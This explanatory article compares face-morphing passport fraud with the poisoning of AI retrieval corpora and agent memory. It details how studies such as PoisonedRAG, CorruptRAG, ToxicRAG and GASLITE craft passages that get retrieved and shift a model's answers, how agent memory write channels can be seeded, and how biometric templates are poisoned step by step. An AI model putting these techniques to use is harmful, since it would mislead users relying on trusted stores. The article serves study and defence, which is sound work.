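# Poisoned reference databases: what face morphing research implies for AI retrieval, agent memory and identity checks

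## What is a poisoned reference gallery, and what do passports and AI memory have in common?

A face morph is a portrait blended from photographs of two or more people so that it resembles each of them. If a passport office accepts one, two people can travel on the same passport. Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their physical traits, have worked on this fraud since 2014. The problem is difficult because every later identity check relies on the stored photograph being correct.

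AI systems now have stores of their own. Many language models look up documents in a database before they answer. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, also keep notes for themselves from one session to the next. Someone who slips a false record into such a store can steer the system later without going near the model. In both settings the store is a reference gallery: the set of records that a system trusts and compares new inputs against. A gallery is poisoned once it holds a record that an attacker made in order to mislead whoever relies on it. (The word comes from AI security. Face researchers speak of morphing attacks.)

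### How one passport comes to serve two people

An accomplice with a clean record and a right to a passport works with a somewhat similar-looking traveller who has no such right. They blend their photos using free software or a phone app. The accomplice applies with their own name and papers and submits the blended photo. The clerk sees a photo that looks like the applicant because half of it comes from the applicant's face. The agency prints the photo in the passport and stores the same image on the passport's chip.

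The traveller then takes the passport to an airport. At an automated border gate, or e-gate, a camera takes a live picture and software compares it with the image in the chip, as Ferrara and Franco (2022) describe. The blend resembles the traveller too, so the gate opens. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance published by NIST, the US standards agency, Ngan and Grother (2025) expect a human officer to notice the resemblance and probably let the traveller pass.

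The passport in this story is real, so officials call it a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document rather than a forgery. *Facial Morphing* (2019), a white paper by the passport vendor IDEMIA, describes a forgery that the German Federal Police found in 2013, a British passport with a morphed photo on a thin overlay stuck over the original picture. An expert can look for an overlay, but a fraudulently obtained genuine passport has none. Even the digital signature on its chip is valid, because the issuing agency wrote that data.

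The main vulnerability is therefore in the application process. Ngan and Grother say the threat is in systems that let people submit their own photos, where nobody knows the file's history. They say governments worry about new passports, domestic renewals, and remote applications by phone.

### Gallery, probe and threshold

Enrolment is the step at which a record enters the gallery. For a passport, this happens when the agency accepts the photo. A bona fide record is a genuine, unmanipulated one. The probe is the new input, such as the live picture at the gate, that the system later compares with its stored records.

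Face recognition software does not compare pixels. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures of the same person lie close together. If e(x) is the embedding of picture x, a common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

s(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

The system declares a match when the similarity score, s, reaches a threshold, τ. Let M be the stored morph, and let a and b be fresh pictures of the accomplice and the traveller, respectively. The fraud works when both s(M, a) ≥ τ and s(M, b) ≥ τ. With a genuine record, only the owner should reach the threshold.

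The test means little unless the pictures are new, because a morph will resemble the photos used to make it. At a NIST conference in 2022, someone from the UK Home Office asked which kind of picture NIST used when it plotted how vulnerable matchers are. Patrick Grother answered "A new image", according to the published question log (NIST, 2022).

Operators usually choose τ to keep the false match rate low. This rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. In the same log, Matteo Ferrara, a morphing researcher at the University of Bologna, mentioned a rate of 0.1% for e-gates and pointed out that the software there also has to handle poor lighting and ageing faces. Because that rate is based on comparisons between strangers, it is a poor guide to how often the software would accept a traveller who supplied half of the stored face.

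Systems use the threshold in two ways. In one-to-one verification, the software compares the probe with a single named record, as at the e-gate. In one-to-many search, it compares the probe with the whole gallery and returns the closest records in order. *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, a set of NIST slides by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, shows a search that returns five people with scores of 0.45, 0.39, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.02. The system would report three of them as matches at a threshold of 0.35, but only one at 0.40. Many passport offices already run searches like this on applications.

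### From a fairy tale to organised crime

The idea entered the research literature in *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014). Its abstract tells the story of a criminal who sees cheap flights to a dream destination, remembers that the police are looking for him, and calls a good friend. The group's own web page, the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, credits the 2014 work with first demonstrating that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to morphs. If IDEMIA has the date of the German case right, at least one fraudster had tried a version of the trick before the paper came out.

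In September 2018 a German activist group, the Peng! Collective, showed that an ordinary passport office would accept a morph. One member, who used the name Billie Hoffman with journalists, applied with a picture that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The office issued the passport. Hoffman told Vice that "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point." The stunt tested only enrolment, not whether Mogherini could have used the passport at a border.

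The best-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia. Matjaž Torkar, deputy commander of the airport police station at Brnik, presented them at the 2022 NIST conference. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), the cases appear to have begun in 2020 with several passengers on one flight. They passed through e-gates without trouble until an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had each paid between €15,000 and €30,000.

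Accounts differ on who applied for these passports. Busch (2022), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, describes Albanian citizens applying for Slovenian passports and travelling to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Written answers in the NIST log from Torkar, who worked on the investigation, suggest instead that Slovenian citizens applied. He says a crime group looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each paying customer. Police found that the fingerprints in the chips of two seized passports matched those of the Slovenian owners, which helped to prosecute an owner. The match also shows that the passports were genuine documents in which only the face image was made to fit two people.

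The number of cases is much less certain. Ngan and colleagues give more than 40 in Slovenia since 2020, while Busch dates more than 40 to the twelve months before September 2021. Both figures come from talks by Torkar, so they should not be added together. Biometric Update reported on a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries by iMARS, a European research project on manipulated identity photos. About half of the agencies had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five each, which makes about 50 cases at most. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* puts the total found by border inspectors around Europe at over 1,000. The surveys may cover different agencies and years, but Science Norway gives no breakdown of its figure, and it deserves less weight than the Slovenian one.

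None of these counts measures how common the fraud is. Ngan and Grother state that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and hard to quantify without technical means of detection, and that the known cases were found through traditional border security and immigration work. People, not software, also found most of the cases in the iMARS survey. The record therefore consists largely of morphs that a person happened to notice, and it leaves out any that got past both the automated gate and the border guard undetected.

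### What counts as an error

A morph detector is separate software from the face matcher. It gives each photo a suspicion score and flags any photo that scores above a threshold. It has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of false records that the detector accepts as genuine; for morphs, this is called MACER in the technical literature, or APCER in older papers. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine records that the detector flags as false, called BSCER or, formerly, BPCER.

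In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan offered an example from one of the leading detectors, which compares a suspect photo with a second, trusted one. As reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, it caught roughly 72% of morphs at a cost of one false alarm per hundred genuine photos. Suppose that an office runs it on 100 morphs and 1,000 genuine photos:

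- The detector catches 72 morphs and lets 28 through, a miss rate of 28%.
- It flags 10 genuine photos, a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The operating point is the threshold in use and the two rates it produces. If the office lowers the threshold, it will catch more morphs but also wrongly flag more honest applicants. A claim that a detector "catches 72%" therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

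Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. A morph can get past the detector and still fail because it doesn't look enough like the traveller. Researchers have to define success for each study, and in AI security their definitions vary a good deal.

### Stores that language models trust

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched from a corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into stages. An indexing step cuts the documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each one. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks that seem most relevant, often reranks them, and places the best of them in the model's prompt. The model then uses those chunks to write its answer.

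Someone with editing rights could add a page to a company wiki that gives a false bank account for payments to a supplier. The indexer would process it like any other page. Three weeks later, an employee could ask the company chatbot where to send the supplier's money. The chatbot would retrieve the false page because it addresses that question, and would pass on the account number. The attacker would not have changed the model or the employee's question.

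Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that insert false material into the store before retrieval. Only four of the 56 defence papers describe defences that work mainly at that stage, by checking the integrity or origin of the store's contents. Passport researchers would find that imbalance odd, because NIST's guidance ranks keeping morphs out of the system among the most effective defences.

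Agent memory is a store that an AI agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define it as a triple (S, W, R):

- S is the store, which persists after a session ends.
- W is the write function, which turns the agent's current context (the text it is working with) into a change to the store.
- R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

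Agent memory is unusual because the agent often decides for itself what to store, in the middle of other work, whereas in a passport office a clerk decides what to enrol. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, or routes by which content gets into memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy to save whatever looks relevant, summarise a long session before the text exceeds the agent's limits, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Content from a web page or email that the agent reads can enter memory through any of these channels.

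An attacker then needs to get the agent to write something, control what it writes, and have a later session retrieve it. Similarly, the accomplice in the passport fraud has to get an application accepted, prepare a photo and wait for a journey. Dash and colleagues add that current agents have no robust way of tracking provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who entered it and how it changed. Once retrieved, a planted note looks like part of the agent's own knowledge.

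### Who plays which part

The table sets these systems side by side, along with the identity check that a company may run when someone opens an account.

| Role | Passport system | Retrieval corpus | Agent memory | Account identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Person who hands in a photo | Whoever writes or uploads a document | Source of the text the agent reads: a user, web page, email or tool | Person opening the account |
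| Issuing office | Passport agency | Indexing step that admits documents | The agent's write function | Agency behind the ID document, or the company if it stores its own photo |
| Reference record | Photo in the chip and the agency's files | Stored chunk and its embedding | Memory entry | Photo on the ID document or in the company's files |
| Probe | Live picture at the border | User's question | Query from a later task | Selfie taken during the check |
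| Matcher | Face recognition software or an officer | Retriever and reranker | Retrieval function | Face recognition software |

In the last column, the attacker can also tamper with the probe. In a 2025 talk, *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs described a phone app for travel authorisations. The app's pictures should have come live from the phone's camera, but some applicants' faces appeared to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince suspected morphing but had no ground truth to confirm it. A manipulated selfie doesn't change the reference record, so it calls for different defences from a poisoned gallery.

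The table's comparison is an inference. NIST's guidance concerns identity photos and the two AI papers concern language models, so a lesson from one may not apply to the other. Ngan and Grother report that detectors that examine a single photo often do very badly on morphs from unfamiliar software, while detectors with a second, trusted photo perform more consistently. If the comparison holds, detectors of poisoned text should also struggle with unfamiliar attacks, and independent evidence should help.

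There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. A morph only has to match a face, whereas a poisoned document has to match the question and then change the model's answer, which may also draw on other documents. An e-gate accepts any match above a fixed threshold, but many retrievers return only the highest-ranking passages, so a false passage has to outrank competing ones.

The most important difference may be how each record can be checked. A passport photo is supposed to show one person, so an office that doubts it can ask that person to come in for a new picture. To check a wiki page about supplier payments, someone has to find the right account number in a source that the attacker has not also edited.

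## How can one false record match several people or questions?

A face matcher accepts any face that is close enough to a stored record, even if that record also matches someone else. If an attacker can place a record between two people's faces, it will match both. The same method works on a document store, where one false document can match several questions.

### Making a morph

The oldest method works directly on the photographs. Software finds landmarks in each face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, and joins them into a mesh of small triangles. It warps both faces until the meshes coincide, then mixes the pixels:

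blend = (1 − α) × warped accomplice + α × warped traveller

The number α is the morphing factor. At 0.5, the two people contribute equally. A lower value makes the photo look more like the accomplice, who has to submit it, but makes the traveller less likely to pass at the gate. Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues (2022), in *Morphing Attack Potential*, tested morphs with factors of 0.5 and 0.3 on four open-source matchers. On their most lenient measure, 53.5% of the morphs at 0.5 succeeded, compared with 25.8% at 0.3.

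Warping leaves traces, especially where the software has misplaced a landmark. Ngan and Grother advise checking around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and looking for skin with inconsistent texture or colour. An attacker can retouch these spots, or remove some of the traces by printing the photo and scanning it. In tests by Ferrara and colleagues, printing and scanning lowered the morphs' success rate only slightly, from 40.5% to 39.1%.

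Later methods generate a new face instead of mixing pixels from existing photos. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real photos. To make a morph, software converts each face into a code from which the GAN can redraw it, averages the two codes and generates a face from the result. The first GAN morphs were 64 by 64 pixels, far too small for a passport, but newer GANs reach 1,024 by 1,024. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, can avoid the visible flaws of both pixel mixing and GANs, according to research that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology presented in May 2026 (Biometric Update, *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*).

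For years, generated morphs looked better than landmark morphs but fooled matchers less often, because the generator tended to lose part of one or both identities. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) largely closed that gap. It mixes the face recognition embeddings of two people and feeds the result to a model built to draw a face from such an embedding. On photos of real people from the public FEI collection, 98.7% of its morphs fooled all three commercial matchers tested, compared with 95.9% for the best landmark tool.

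Their other results are more mixed. On synthetic faces, 63.6% of the new morphs fooled all three matchers, compared with 74.0% for the best landmark tool. Scores rose close to 100% when the team compared each morph with ten varied pictures per person, but they had generated those pictures with the same underlying model, which they acknowledge favours their method. Better evidence comes from a comparison using live pictures from working border gates, some at Lisbon and Athens airports, in which the new method beat six others.

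These tools will blend any two faces, but some pairs make much better morphs. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice if a man and a woman share a photo. People of the same sex and of similar age and race are harder to catch, and same-sex siblings or twins are harder still. Even morphs of ordinary pairs often fool people. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented at the same 2026 workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as pictures of the fraudster. Many early experiments paired people at random, according to the survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), so their results probably understate how often a carefully matched pair would succeed.

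### The point between two faces

Geometry shows why the fraud works so well. Think of each embedding as an arrow of length one, so that the cosine similarity of two faces a and b is simply their dot product, a·b. The best place for a false record is halfway between them, scaled back to length one:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

The length of a + b is √(2 + 2a·b), and the dot product of a + b with a is 1 + a·b. Dividing the second by the first gives the similarity of the midpoint to each person:

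m·a = m·b = √((1 + a·b) / 2)

Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) express the same result in angles in *Worst-Case Morphs*. If the two faces are an angle θ apart, the midpoint is θ/2 from each. They call any image that maps to that midpoint a worst-case morph.

Suppose the matcher finds no similarity between two people, so a·b = 0. Their midpoint still has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them, far above an illustrative threshold of 0.4. If they look somewhat alike, with a·b = 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.81. An ideal morph would therefore match both people even if they don't look alike. Choosing look-alikes still helps the morph get past a human officer, and it leaves more margin for error if the blend misses the midpoint.

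Nor does the construction stop at two. For n people whose embeddings are all at right angles, the best shared point has a similarity of 1/√n to each. That is 0.58 for three people and 0.41 for six, so at a threshold of 0.4 one record could serve six strangers. A seventh would bring it down to 0.38. If every pair in the group has some similarity c, the formula becomes

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

and the value never falls below √c, however large n gets. With c = 0.2 it stays above 0.44, and one point would match a group of any size. Few passport frauds need that, but it matters a great deal for text.

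Real morphs do worse than this, partly because the gate takes a new photo. If a new photo of the accomplice has a similarity of 0.8 to the one used in the morph, and the difference is unrelated to the traveller, the new photo's similarity to the midpoint of the two strangers drops from 0.71 to about 0.57. Under the same assumption, the number of people who can share a record falls from six to four.

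The other reason is that a neural network doesn't necessarily map the average of two pictures to the midpoint of their embeddings. Anyone with the matcher can calculate the ideal embedding, but they still have to turn it back into a face. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) does this with a second network trained to reconstruct faces from the matcher's embeddings.

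Kelly and colleagues tried a similar approach on 506 pairs of similar-looking people. They trained their image generator against one matcher, MobileFaceNet, and tested the morphs on two matchers not used in training. The table shows the share of morphs that matched both people.

| Matcher | Landmark morphs | GAN morphs | Calculated midpoint | Generated approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
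| VGG16 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 66.3% | 100% | 61.1% |

The calculated midpoint performs best on every matcher because the researchers recalculated it for each one. An actual image can't change between matchers, and the midpoint between two people for one network may not be the midpoint for another. The old landmark method, which isn't tailored to any particular network, did better than Kelly and colleagues' images on both unfamiliar matchers. However, Kelly and colleagues trained their generator to keep the picture looking like the accomplice, so a clerk would see only the accomplice's face while the software would match the picture to both people. At 112 by 112 pixels, the pictures are too small for a passport application.

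### Counting the morphs that work

The table's percentages are a standard measure called the mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR. The 2020 survey credits it to Scherhag and colleagues. For N morphs, let S(i, j) be the similarity between morph i and a fresh picture of its contributor j. Then

MMPMR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[minⱼ S(i, j) > τ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The minimum is there because the fraud depends on the weaker match. A morph that scores 0.62 with the accomplice and 0.38 with the traveller fails at a threshold of 0.4.

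In its basic form MMPMR uses one picture per person and one matcher. A border gate may take several pictures, and an attacker rarely knows which software it runs. Ferrara and colleagues therefore proposed Morphing Attack Potential, or MAP, which the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 has since adopted. It is a grid. The entry MAP[r, c] is the share of morphs that match both people in at least r attempts each, on at least c matchers. Moving down the grid demands a steadier resemblance, and moving right demands one that holds across different software. (The formula counts matchers separately for each person. A morph can therefore score in the first column even if one matcher accepts only the accomplice and a different one accepts only the traveller.)

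Their own example covers 5,748 morphs, four matchers and ten gate pictures per person:

| | At least 1 matcher | All 4 matchers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 attempt | 39.6% | 1.3% |
| All 10 attempts | 7.6% | 0.0% |

These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because three of the four matchers also rejected more than a quarter of genuine comparisons. No airport could use software that rejects so many genuine matches, and such software will reject morphs as well. In the Arc2Morph experiments, between 70% and 96% of the FEI morphs from each of seven landmark tools fooled all three commercial matchers.

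### Better matchers, same weakness

To track whether morphs stop working as face recognition improves, NIST's *FATE MORPH* page plots each matcher's MMPMR against its false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. NIST sets every matcher's threshold so that it accepts one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers.

In May 2026 Mei Ngan showed that false non-match rates had fallen markedly over seven years for five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. But their vulnerability to morphs had improved "little if at all" in that time, as Biometric Update put it.

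The geometry suggests a reason, though NIST does not give it. As software gets better at recognising people despite differences in age, lighting and pose, it rates a new photo of someone as more similar to their stored one. If the similarity between a new photo of the accomplice and an ordinary stored one rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the new photo's similarity to an ideal morph of the accomplice and a stranger also rises, from 0.57 to 0.67.

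An operator could respond by raising the threshold above 0.71, since genuine pictures scoring 0.95 would still pass. But operators usually set the threshold by how often it wrongly accepts strangers, so they use the improvement to shorten queues instead. A stricter threshold would also do little against a morph of two close look-alikes, because the morph would be similar to both. This may be why Ngan hopes that work on "the twins problem" will help, since software that could distinguish twins would have to place similar faces much further apart.

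Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was somewhat more optimistic at the same workshop. Biometric Update reported that early results with MAP suggest matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, while the attacks are also improving. NIST's seven-year record with named commercial products is the stronger evidence for now.

### A poisoned passage has to be retrieved and believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set two conditions for a poisoned passage. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must be among the k passages that the system fetches for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but wouldn't contain the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore write each passage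 in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to state the false claim.

They inserted five such passages per question into a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. Without the attacker having access to the retriever or the model, the model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack before testing a defence and got lower success rates, from 64% to 87% on three question sets. Their system retrieved fifty passages per question, so the five false ones made up at most a tenth of the passages given to the model.

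Five passages for one question is a lot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked at what a retriever normally returns for 50 questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. PoisonedRAG could win by outnumbering the truth. So they allowed every attack a single passage, on three question sets and four OpenAI models:

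| Attack, one passage per question | How often the retriever returned it | How often the model gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage tuned only for similarity to the question | 99–100% | 1–10% |
| PoisonedRAG | 97–100% | 48–83% |
| CorruptRAG, their own method | at least 98% where reported | 84–98% |

The system almost always retrieved the false text in all three attacks, but the attacks differed in how often the model's answer followed it. CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated, which makes the genuine passages retrieved with it look like examples of an old mistake. This helps explain why the attack worked about as well with thirty retrieved passages as with five.

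Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *ToxicRAG*. They use a single document that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. For example, Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but one false document attributes the old cast lists to a labelling error and names Hugh Grant in the role. Across three question sets, the method succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. But Lu and colleagues searched very small stores, with as few as 115 genuine passages, compared with over 2.6 million in the full collection. The results therefore provide evidence about how persuasive such documents are, but little about whether a search would find them in a large corpus.

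These results don't show how the strongest current systems would behave, because Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Lu and colleagues used open models with four to eight billion parameters.

### One passage for many questions

All these attacks target a question the attacker knows in advance. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) set the harder goal of creating a passage that the retriever returns for a broad set of questions, including some the attacker has never seen.

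The mathematics is the same as for faces. If q₁ to qₙ are the embeddings of sample questions and p is the embedding of the passage, their average similarity is

p · (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, use this to show that the attacker should aim at the average of the question vectors. For two vectors of equal length, this is the same as aiming in the direction of the midpoint between two faces. They keep the attacker's message intact and add a string of words that moves the passage towards the average. The added words often read as gibberish, which filters can look for.

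How far one passage reaches depends on how closely the questions are related. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on a corpus of 8.8 million passages, always using questions that the attack had not seen:

- For questions about a single topic, such as Harry Potter, ten poisoned passages were enough. On six of the nine retrievers at least one of them reached the top ten for more than half of the questions, on average across eight topics.
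- For questions about anything at all, one passage reached the top ten 0% of the time. With a hundred passages, the figure was between 5% and 20% for most retrievers.

This fits the earlier formula, in which the best shared point keeps a similarity of at least √c, because c is higher for questions about one topic than for questions about everything. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that retrievers were easier to attack when their embeddings crowded into one region, and crowding raises c for every pair of questions.

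Some retrievers score passages by dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product also rewards length, so an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Retrievers that use it proved more vulnerable. One of them, Contriever, returned a single poisoned passage in the top ten for every unseen question on a topic. Poisoning research often uses Contriever, including in the main CorruptRAG tests, so results from Contriever alone may exaggerate the danger to other retrievers. CorruptRAG did about as well when Zhang and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, probably because matching one known question is easy on any retriever.

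### Beating a threshold and beating the competition

Most retrievers have no fixed threshold like an e-gate's. A lone poisoned passage p enters the top k for a question q only if

s(p, q) > tₖ(q)

where tₖ(q) is the similarity of the kth-best genuine passage. The attacker faces a different threshold for every question, and the other documents set it. A well-covered subject has a high one. For an obscure question that nobody has written about, it may be very low. Adding a million honest passports to an agency's files does nothing to protect a traveller's stolen identity at a one-to-one gate, whereas adding good documents to a corpus can push a false one out.

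In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to one picture so that its embedding moved towards the average of 100 captions. A system that finds pictures from captions then ranked that picture first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions. The ordinary picture that the system retrieved most often ranked first for 102.

Their measurements also provide a check on the geometry. Two random captions had an average similarity of 0.219, which predicts a similarity of about 0.47 (the square root of 0.219) between the average of the captions and the individual ones. The measured value was 0.454. The altered picture reached 0.392, and it outranked the correct pictures because their similarity to their own captions averaged only 0.311. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would have rejected the altered picture, but also the average correct one.

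When the researchers searched with pictures instead of captions, an altered picture had to outrank closer genuine matches, because genuine pictures resemble one another more than they resemble captions. With the same embedding model, an altered picture came first for only 5.5% of searches, though it made the top ten for 87.7% in a gallery of 200.

A false record can still rank highly when it competes with many genuine ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten advertisements for it to a corpus that already contained passages promoting real phones. Ten plain copies never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised ones did for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone. Text about the iPhone, which appeared in some 115,000 passages, reached the top ten about as often.

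The attackers also differ in what they know. Two people conspiring to share a passport know exactly whose faces will be checked at the gate, while someone poisoning a corpus has to guess how strangers will phrase their questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) assumes an attacker who has permission to add or change documents, a sample of likely questions and knowledge of the embedding model. Knowledge of the model is easier to get because many retrievers are public, but the passport conspirators can manage without any of the three.

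Finally, a morph only has to open the gate, but a poisoned passage has to be retrieved and then change the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into a chat program, added ten poisoned passages that disparaged the hero and asked 20 questions about him. The program retrieved a poisoned passage for 65% of the questions, but only 35% of its answers were hostile. A general insult also suits almost any question about Harry Potter, whereas a false account number for one supplier is useful to the attacker only when someone asks for that number, even if the passage is close enough to other questions to be retrieved for them.

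## How is a store that updates itself poisoned over time?

A passport photo stays the same until the passport expires, so a morph has to be good enough on the day someone enrols it. But a phone that unlocks by face recognition keeps updating its stored record as its owner ages or grows a beard. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a series of pictures, each close enough to the stored record to be accepted. Each accepted picture moves the record a little closer to the attacker's own face.

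AI agents also revise their own stores, but an attacker rarely needs a long series of inputs there. Often one sentence is enough.

### Moving a stored face step by step

Biometric researchers call the stored record a template. In template self-update, the system adds the picture from a successful login to the template without asking anyone. Apple's Face ID works this way, according to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic), which cites a 2017 Apple guide. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates the template.

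In 2012 Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, showed how to exploit self-update. Their face login stored one template per person, the average of n enrolment pictures. If c is that average and x is a newly accepted picture, the update is

c′ = c + (x − c) / n

With n = 10, the template moves a tenth of the way towards the new picture. The system ignores any picture further than a distance d from the template. The attacker therefore prepares a fake face at exactly distance d, in the direction of their own face, and holds a printout in front of the camera. The template moves by d/n. They prepare the next fake from the template's new position and repeat the process until the template reaches their own face.

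The number of fakes depends on whether n stays fixed or grows with each update. If D is the distance between the victim's template and the attacker's face, the attacker needs at least

- nD/d fakes if n stays fixed
- n(e^(D/d) − 1) fakes if n grows, because each new picture then counts for less than the one before

Suppose that n = 10 and the attacker's face is twice as far away as the system allows for an update. The attacker needs 20 fakes under the fixed rule and 64 under the growing one. At three times the allowed distance, they need 30 and 191. The fixed rule keeps up better with an owner's ageing face, but it also lets an attacker poison the store with fewer fakes.

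Biggio and colleagues tested every pairing of attacker and victim among 40 people. With n fixed at 10, most attacks finished within 10 to 20 fakes, but an attacker could get in before finishing. After five fakes, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, and the victim could still log in as before. After ten, the attacker's rate approached 50% for most victims, but the system also rejected the victims much more often.

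This test favoured the attacker, who knew the victim's template and the system's thresholds. The victim also never logged in during the attack. But the attack worked even though the update threshold was so high that most genuine users never triggered an update. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to systems with several templates per person, to other matchers and to attackers who know less.

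### Glasses that get weaker

Lovisotto and colleagues saw a problem with printed faces. Someone who can fool the camera with a printout of the victim can already log in, and has no need to poison anything. A victim who gets locked out will also enrol again, which wipes out the attacker's work. They therefore designed an attack for someone who shows the camera their own face behind a pair of coloured glasses and wants the victim to notice nothing:

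1. The attacker finds one photo of the victim, for example on social media.
2. Software computes colour patterns for the glasses that push the attacker's embedding towards the victim's. It keeps the whole series, from patterns that barely change the embedding to ones that change it a great deal.
3. The attacker wears the weakest pattern that they expect the system to accept. If the system rejects it, they try a stronger one.
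4. The system accepts the picture and adds it to the template, so the range of faces it will accept now reaches a little further towards the attacker.
5. The attacker repeats this with weaker patterns until they can log in without glasses.

In step 3 the attacker has to guess, because they can't see the template. Practising on other people's photos helped a lot, and the system accepted patterns chosen this way at least 79% of the time.

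Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of people, drawing the glasses onto existing photos. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The results for one widely used network, FaceNet, show how much depends on the way a system compares a new face with its stored samples:

| What the system compares a new face with | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
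|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| A learned boundary around the stored samples | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| The nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Averaging the samples dilutes each poisoned one, but a system that matches against the nearest sample lacks this protection because each accepted picture immediately becomes a reference of its own. On all three networks tested, over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten injections.

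Those attackers had a copy of the target system's network. Attackers who had to design their glasses on a different network succeeded only about 15% of the time, mostly because the target system never accepted their first picture. Kelly and colleagues' morphs also matched the network they were built for far more often than they matched other networks.

Throughout, the victim could still log in almost as reliably as before. The result is much like a morph, in that one stored record matches two people, but nobody tampered with enrolment. Attackers with more access need fewer steps. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined a face login with a single crafted image, but their attacker could add that image to the system's training data.

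### A detector that looks for steady movement

Poisoned samples have to pull the template towards one particular face, so they should all lie in roughly the same direction from its centre. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For each update it takes the difference between the template's centre c and the new sample xᵢ,

Δᵢ = c − xᵢ

and then computes the cosine of the angle between one difference and the next:

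cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

A value near 1 means that two consecutive updates moved in the same direction. If the value is too high, the system treats the updates as an attack and removes the samples.

A genuine user can also produce a run of samples that all differ from the old template in the same way, for example by growing a moustache. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested the detector on over a million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. Its equal error rate, the value at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, was between 7% and 14%. Glasses, especially sunglasses, were the hardest case because they shift a face's embedding in a very predictable direction.

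At that operating point the detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. (The error rates count pairs of consecutive samples, whereas the 99% counts attacks.)

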